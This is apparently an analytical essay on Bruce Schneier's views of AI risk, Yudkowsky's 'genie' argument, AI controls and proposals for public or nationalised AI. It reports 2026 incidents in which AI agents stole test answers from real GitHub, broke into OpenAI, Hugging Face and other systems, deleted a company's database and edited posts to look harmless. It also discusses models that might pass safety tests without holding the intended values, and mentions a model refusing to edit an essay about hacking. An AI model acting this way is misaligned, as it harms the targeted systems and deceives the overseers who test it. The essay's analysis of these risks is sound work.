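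The cause of the behaviour is harder to establish. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier wrote that the model stole the answers because it "didn't understand the difference" between stealing them and solving the puzzles. But Inside AI Policy reported that in the AI Security Institute's tests, the agents seemed at one point to recognise that they were using the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Institute had not told them what was off limits online, so they may not have known that anything was, but they probably did not mistake the site for part of the test. More context might correct a misunderstanding, but it would help much less with a model that disregards the context it already has.

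Schneier has also been inconsistent about responsibility. In July, he and Raghavan wrote that if an AI betrays the reasonable meaning of an instruction, "that's the AI's misbehavior, not the user's". A commenter, Chris Heinz, answered that "the human is where the buck stops". He argued that a construction company that builds a bridge with steel it knows is unreliable cannot plead that it never intended the bridge to fall. Schneier's September post is closer to Heinz's view.

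Schneier's two statements are compatible if the "user" is a customer booking a flight and the "prompter" is a company testing its own model. Even then, it is unclear who pays when the customer's agent hacks the airline. A reader called Lambda, commenting under the Guardian essay that Schneier and Raghavan reposted as *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), imagined a million people giving their agents instructions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a break-in. On average, there would be one victim and no one with criminal intent to prosecute. Lambda wondered about compulsory insurance.

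### Yudkowsky's genies

Yudkowsky had used genies to make a similar argument in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He divided powerful, intelligent genies into those you can trust to do "what I should wish for" and those that make every wish dangerous. In his main example, you ask a wish-granting machine to get your mother away from a burning building, and a gas explosion hurls her body out. You can add conditions, but there will always be another terrible way to satisfy them, because what you want depends on everything you value. Schneier's 2021 account of Midas relies on the same point.

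Yudkowsky and Schneier disagree about what the genie lacks. In a note later added to the essay, Yudkowsky denies having argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. His point is about what people would have to get an AI to want. An AI could know that you wanted your mother alive and still not care. Schneier usually attributes genie behaviour to missing context, and in *AIs as Modern Genies* he and Raghavan write that grasping the unstated background to a request is "not yet among its skills".

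Schneier and Raghavan expect agents to get better at avoiding genie behaviour, as they did at resisting prompt injection. That is reasonable if the behaviour comes from poor understanding, because understanding should improve as models do. If Yudkowsky is right, a model could learn to pass tests for genie behaviour without acquiring the values those tests are meant to check, and its better understanding would make it more dangerous.

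The incidents of 2026 give Yudkowsky some support. The agent that edited its posts to look harmless must have been able to predict what people would object to. But it may have predicted only the maintainer's objections and assumed that its testers wanted the attack to succeed, since they had told it to act as a cybersecurity expert in a hacking contest. Schneier told Inside AI Policy that deception is a normal part of cybersecurity and therefore of the material models learn from. Schneier and Raghavan come close to Yudkowsky's view when they call agents "indifferent to the gap between what we tell them and what we mean", since an agent could understand that gap and still be indifferent to it.

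Impossibly Stupid, the reader who had objected to Schneier's comparison of AI with pandemics in 2023, rejected both explanations. Under the August post, he wrote that the models understand and choose nothing, that they are "stupid squirrels of slop", and that the real lesson was OpenAI's incompetence at security. Schneier agrees about the security, and told Inside AI Policy that "OpenAI screwed up really badly." But a model can break into a company without understanding anything in a human sense, so the objection is little reason to think the models less dangerous.

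Schneier has moved closest to the existential-risk camp in how he treats the paper clip maximiser. In 2023, he and Sanders relayed Chiang's view of it as a caricature of a start-up's business plan. In 2026, he and Raghavan called it "the ultimate golem genie", the extreme case of the behaviour they want to measure. They wrote that today's agents cannot turn the world into paper clips, but that an agent might charge a million paper clips to your credit card. Schneier now describes the same mechanism as Yudkowsky, but does not say how far he thinks it could go.

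### Brooks's early warnings

If AI's possible harms range from unwanted paper clips to extinction, it matters whether people will have time to stop partway. In 2023, Schneier twice cited Rodney Brooks to argue that they would. In the passage Schneier quoted, Brooks predicts that "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" will come before any truly dangerous ones, and that grumpy, annoying and arrogant machines will come even earlier. Schneier took this to mean that people would see new security risks coming. In the factions essay, he and Sanders added that "we will have time to change course". That is a much stronger claim, because people can see a danger and fail to act on it.

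So far, the lesser dangers have come first. After the backward-driving vacuum cleaner, an agent deleted a company's database and backups in April 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a blind spot in AI policy. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot".

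But people did not always notice the warnings when they came. According to news reports that commenters quoted under Schneier and Raghavan's Guardian essay, Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three break-ins, the earliest from April. In 2021, Schneier had given a reason to expect such delays. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests and nobody caught them for years, he noted, and an AI might invent the same trick without anyone knowing. Its makers might then be unable to work out what it had done. He returned to opaque systems in a talk described in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), using the example of the fictional computer Deep Thought, which answers the ultimate question with "42" and cannot explain why.

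He returned to hidden failures in an August 2026 speech, published in November as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). He said that an AI that hacks a system inadvertently is worse than a person who tells it to, "because we might never know it happened". That is hard to reconcile with Brooks's visible warnings. It also fits less well with Schneier's September post, in which he was "much more worried" about human hackers using AI than about AI acting autonomously.

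Schneier also told Harvard Magazine, in *Prepare for AI Hackers*, that AI "doesn't progress linearly in ways you can nicely predict." He cited the game of Go, which most experts had thought AI could never master. If abilities arrive in jumps, some of Brooks's intermediate machines may never appear. A series of small failures is also poor evidence about the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares fear, one so capable that nobody could undo its first serious failure.

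The claim about changing course has held up worst. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute planned tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests and prompts. But Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington the week after the company's disclosure, pressing for a speedy release of its latest model, which had just taken part in the attack. Schneier and Raghavan write that laws, unions and courts eventually shaped earlier technologies, "usually after significant preventable damage". By then Schneier had declared every attempt to control AI futile, and his remaining advice was to give defenders the best models available.

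## The case for publicly owned AI and the objections to it

Schneier's larger answer to corporate control of AI is for governments to build some of it themselves. He and Sanders have argued for this since 2023, first asking for a federal programme alongside the companies. By August 2026, they wanted the US government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them.

### From a public option to nationalisation

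Schneier and Sanders first made the case in Foreign Policy in June 2023, about two weeks after Schneier explained why he had signed the extinction statement. *On the Need for an AI Public Option* asked Congress to fund and direct the development of language models that anyone could reuse, with the experts working inside federal agencies. One training run for a competitive model cost more than $100 million, which governments could afford as well as corporations could. Chips, cloud data centres and most applications could stay in private hands. A reader called Fabri asked what would stop a cloud company from spying on a public model or manipulating it. Another, Ted, asked whether anyone had worked out a budget and an organisational structure, neither of which was in the essay.

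The phrase "public option" comes from the American health care debate, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), Schneier wrote that public models would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice for companies to match. A "transparent and accountable agency" would run them. The public would have a say in whether to train on copyrighted works, how to ration access when computing power ran short, and how to license sensitive uses such as policing.

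Schneier has been less consistent about who may build these models. In June 2023, he and Sanders said nonprofit projects could not replace a public option because donors and leaders change, and because OpenAI had effectively abandoned its nonprofit origins. But Boucher (2023), a blogger who fears AI companies more than runaway AI, quotes an essay in which Schneier also counts models from universities and nonprofits as public.

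In March 2026, Schneier and Sanders applied the argument to Canada, whose government was spending $2 billion over five years on a "sovereign" computing strategy. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, they warn that the money may go to American companies, and propose that Canadian universities and public agencies build and run models instead. Despite the title, they do not propose seizing any company. One of their examples is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations beforehand, and some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company did so only after the shooting. Schneier and Sanders want democratic institutions to decide such cases. A reader, Nick Felker, asked whether a national chatbot would then secretly watch every resident. A government that runs both the chatbot and the police would need stricter rules than a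 company does, but the essay does not propose any.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed instead that the US government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, hold it in a sovereign wealth fund, and use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published in the Guardian in June 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but expect ownership to corrupt the government. A fund that owns part of Nvidia gains when Nvidia sells more chips, so the government would have a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. They argue that Norway's oil investments have held back its climate policy without making the oil companies greener. They would rather tax the companies to share the wealth, for example through Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise on data centres' energy use, and build public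 models to influence the technology.

Two months later, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further than the senator in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because their models are expensive, lose their value within months and have free competitors close behind. If the companies collapse, they say, the government should turn their research arms into national laboratories under Congress. It should run their computing as a utility, like electricity or water, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated fees. Researchers would get civil-service pay, and executives and investors would get no golden parachute.

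In June, Schneier and Sanders had said the idea was not to seize corporate AI "as a public asset". The two essays are still compatible on the main point, since a wholly public laboratory has no share price to protect. But the August plan weakens the competition that the public option relied on. They now hope to save money and energy by ending the companies' "dueling training runs". The government would also regulate the remaining private companies while running their largest rivals.

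No named critic is known to have answered the August essay, but readers of Schneier's blog did, mostly with hostility. One of them, AL, wrote that if the companies fail, "someone will buy the pieces". The essay's own economic argument supports him, because if free models can match the companies' products within months, it is not clear what taxpayers would be rescuing. Schneier and Sanders say the value lies in the companies' talented scientists and engineers, but those employees are free to leave.

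### Apertus

Schneier and Sanders's main working example is Apertus, a language model released in September 2025. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using federal money. According to Schneier and Sanders, the researchers used existing public supercomputers running on hydropower and trained the model on appropriately licensed data, without pirated works or poorly paid labour from the Global South. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They estimate that this is perhaps a hundredth as many as the largest corporate models have, though companies rarely publish the figure. Anyone can use Apertus for free or build on it, and data centres in Switzerland, Australia, Germany and Singapore run it.

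Schneier and Sanders say it performs a year or two behind the major companies' models but is "more than adequate" for the vast majority of uses. Their earlier figures suggest that this gap can matter a lot. In *Trust Issues*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) reported that OpenAI's model of November 2022 scored about 30 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning. Two years later, the company's o1 model scored 78 percent, above experts with PhDs. The gap may not matter for a chatbot that helps people fill in forms, but it could matter for flagging early signs of cancer, one of the uses they imagine for Canada.

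By June 2026, Schneier and Sanders accepted that Apertus "doesn't seriously compete" on benchmarks, but praised its transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules. It can therefore show that a company could disclose its data and respect copyright, but it puts little pressure on anyone to build a better model. China has stronger free models, but Apertus has an advantage over most of them because outsiders can find out what went into it. Schneier and Sanders had insisted on this distinction between free and open models in 2024, when they said there was "virtually nothing open" about Meta's free models because Meta hid the training data. By 2026, Schneier was using "open" more loosely, and a reader, Matthias Urlichs, asked him to say "open-weight" when a developer releases only the finished model.

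Giving a model away does not make it usable by everyone. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that only a few organisations can supply the computing, further training and oversight that a model needs. They want public institutions to provide these. Their argument supports the part of Schneier and Sanders's plan that deals with running models after they are built.

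### Cost and talent

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and was once a contractor in government supercomputing, thinks the state cannot match the leading laboratories. His *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) does not mention Schneier. It criticizes a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, which he read as a proposal for the government to build everything from chips to applications.

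Lockwood's main objection is that, to compete, the government would have to pay AI researchers more than it pays the president and offer them a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget, since every idle week would waste a fortune. He rejects comparisons with the moon landing because nobody could make money by going to the moon, whereas companies already want to build AI. He calls it "not tractable, full stop" to build frontier models in government so that researchers can inspect them for safety.

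Some of these objections don't apply to Schneier and Sanders, who never wanted the government to own the whole supply chain. They had also answered the complaint about quality in 2023, when they wrote that broader access would be worth having even if public AI were slower and worse. Apertus supports their case better than that argument does, because public researchers finished a usable model on shared machines. It does not meet Lockwood's challenge for a government laboratory to finish training a trillion-parameter model, but its Swiss developers were not trying to reach the frontier.

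Lockwood's objection applies fully to the nationalisation plan. Schneier and Sanders reply that researchers who dislike civil-service pay can go elsewhere, if any private laboratory can still afford them. This reply works only if the whole industry fails at once. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed but Google did not, Google could hire their best people, and the government would be left with models that were quickly going out of date.

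### Trusting the state

Schneier and Sanders support publicly owned AI without claiming that governments deserve much trust. In 2023, they called the US government "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency". In *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy*, they admit that a nation could build AI "for the benefit or oppression of its own citizens". But they argue that public bodies, even corruptible ones, "at least offer electoral means of public control", and that people could still use private AI.

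*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), an unnamed blogger's reply to the policy analyst Todd Tucker, doubts that public ownership brings democratic control. It argues that if a few government experts make complicated decisions without much transparency, the result is bureaucratic control, and that detailed regulation of private companies might be better. It adds that foreigners who already fear depending on American AI would trust it less if Washington owned part of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, warned in response to Senator Bernie Sanders that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Fortune, 2026). Schneier's objection to Sanders's fund was close to Sacks's.

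Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, thought the current administration would use nationalised AI for "authoritarian control". Schneier and Sanders had given some support to this concern in a Guardian essay two months earlier. They complained that the federal government had quietly disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in President Biden's last year, and that many of the plans would hand sensitive functions to machines.

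Elections are a weak check on decisions like these, because people vote every few years, mostly on other issues, and cannot vote on a model's training data. Independent audits or a board that the president could not dismiss would be stronger checks, but Schneier and Sanders have not designed their agency in that much detail, so Ted's question from 2023 remains unanswered.

### Problem-solving and politics

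Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, had a more basic objection to today's AI, whoever owns it. In the essay that opened a 2024 Boston Review forum, *The AI We Deserve*, he proposed a "radically utopian" alternative to both the realists and the "refuseniks" who reject AI. He criticised AI for serving instrumental reason, the efficient pursuit of goals chosen in advance. He preferred what he called eolithic uses, after the eolith, a stone that someone picks up because its shape suggests a purpose.

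Schneier and Sanders replied in the forum that solving problems "is not a bad thing", and that Morozov himself used AI to learn languages. They blamed corporate ownership instead, and offered BLOOM and SEA-LION as alternatives. A research collaboration had trained BLOOM on public computers with freely licensed data, and SEA-LION was the Singaporean government's model for Southeast Asian languages. They admitted that neither was the eolithic tool Morozov had in mind.

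The reply shows that Morozov does not object to every goal, but it leaves part of his case unanswered, because a public agency can be as narrowly devoted to efficiency as a company. Another participant in the Boston Review forum singled out his conclusion that "'Democratic AI' requires actual democracy". That point is harder for Schneier and Sanders to answer, because they rely on democratic oversight to make public AI trustworthy. Schneier has since come close to agreeing. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) recommends public AI, liability, taxes and the break-up of monopolies, then adds that "as long as money controls politics, very little will get done."

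Reviewers of *Rewiring Democracy* made related complaints, in reviews that Schneier reposts on his website. Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review for *Nature*, expects many readers to sympathise with the book's goals for public AI, but she thinks its premise, that democracy is an information system for turning individual preferences into policy, "fatally undermines" those goals. People form their preferences partly by arguing and governing together, she writes, and some of their interests conflict however good the data is. She particularly dislikes the idea of AI proxies that would vote for people without consulting them. Diab, in a review also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, has similar doubts about the premise but calls the proposal for more public systems "sensible".

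Their criticism is strongest where AI would take part in politics. It has less force against a public model that helps a clerk with paperwork, because the case for such a model does not depend on any theory of democracy. Other reviewers doubted that the reforms could happen. *Rewiring Democracy Offers a Nuanced Examination of AI's Impact* calls them "more aspirational than achievable", and *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025) questions the value of transparency when even the engineers cannot explain a model's output.

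### Open models and dangerous abilities

If anyone can download a public model, so can people who want to do harm. A commenter called DangerousIntelligence raised this with Schneier in March 2024. The commenter thought an AI more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, and concluded that the public option "should be the only option" and should be confined to laboratories ready to shut down at the first unexplained gain in intelligence. The commenter argued that nobody outside should be able to download the code, because a clever high-school student might run it on a few gaming computers without the safeguards. Schneier did not reply in the thread.

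Schneier has since strengthened this worry. In his July 2026 essay on the OpenAI break-in, he wrote that a free and open model cannot have guardrails, and that "nothing can stop you" from using one for a cyberattack. A month earlier, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, he had called for open public models, along with open harnesses that "balance capability and safety". But anyone who downloads the model can replace the harness. He does not discuss leaving hacking material out of the training data, which would be harder to undo.

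Apertus adds little to the danger, because better models are already free to download. The newest models from a nationalised OpenAI or Anthropic would add much more. Schneier and Sanders say such models "could become open", without saying whether the public could download them. If people could, the agency would lose the power to license sensitive uses that Schneier and Sanders proposed for it in 2024, because it could refuse a police force access to a model on its own servers but could not take back a downloaded copy.

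### Export bans and the futility of control

Schneier wrote the Fable essay in response to an export ban. Anthropic had released Fable, a restricted version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government classified it as a dangerous munition and barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off access for everyone. Schneier had access again by late July, when he complained that Fable would not edit his essay about hacking.

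He argued that the ban would not help, because AI was becoming more capable everywhere. He estimated that the other leading companies were no more than a few months behind and open models less than a year behind. A company in Prague had already reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable hacking results with a smaller model and a more sophisticated harness. A ban could bring a short delay, which "might be useful" if the world used the time to reach an agreement on what to do, but he saw no mechanism for reaching one.

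After the OpenAI break-in, Schneier called controls on AI futile, including export controls on chips, limits on who may use a model, blocks on certain questions, kill switches and a pause in research. He wrote that most do not apply beyond national borders, and most do not affect models that people run on their own machines. They can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, restrictions on American frontier models kept Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese model. Schneier wanted the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills.

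Yet that June, he and Sanders had welcomed a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, and he still wants antitrust enforcement and more transparency. These positions are mostly consistent, because an export ban fails once an equally good model is available elsewhere, while a German court can hold Google liable for its mistakes there regardless of what a Chinese laboratory does. In *Rewiring Democracy*, he and Sanders advise regulators to focus on the choices of people and organisations rather than the size or abilities of models.

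Liability fits Schneier's position less well when the harm is a cyberattack. A company that must pay for the damage its model does has a strong reason to block hacking questions and vet its customers, which are two of the controls Schneier calls futile. He would need an exemption for defenders, and he has not proposed one.

He also mixes up controls that cannot work with laws that Congress is unlikely to pass. He writes that any regulation "needs to be global" and that the industry's money will make American rules ineffective. But that money is just as much an obstacle to antitrust enforcement and public AI, which he still recommends. Some national rules would clearly be useful. Toner pointed out in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public, or even the government, about the break-in. A duty to report such incidents would work no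 matter how many open models China released.

### What an advocate of a pause could answer

An advocate of a pause could agree that national controls can be evaded. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would be international, and Schneier himself calls AI a "species-level problem" that needs coordinated action. He objects to a worldwide pause because he thinks countries will not agree to one. That political forecast may be right, but people were also pessimistic about nuclear arms control.

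Schneier's evidence about copying also partly supports a pause. He says open-source developers hurried to build better harnesses after Mythos showed what was possible. If the leading laboratories stopped training more capable models, everyone else would have less to imitate. Schneier could answer that harnesses need neither massive data nor data centres, so developers could keep improving what existing models can do. A pause would then only slow progress, but that still has some value for anyone who thinks the world needs time.

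The two sides also have different dangers in mind. Giving defenders the best models makes sense against hackers, because defenders can find and fix the flaws that hackers would exploit. Nobody has an equivalent defence against an AI that has permanently escaped human control. Schneier's argument that the genie is out of the bottle concerns existing models, but advocates of a pause mainly worry about future ones.

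Schneier and Sanders's nationalisation plan includes a partial slowdown. They want the public laboratories to limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public, and to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. One country would then be holding back two of its best laboratories while Chinese developers carried on, and Schneier says this same problem makes a pause futile. He and Sanders could reply that they want to save money and energy, not to contain a dangerous technology, but a government that could set limits for those reasons could also set them for safety.
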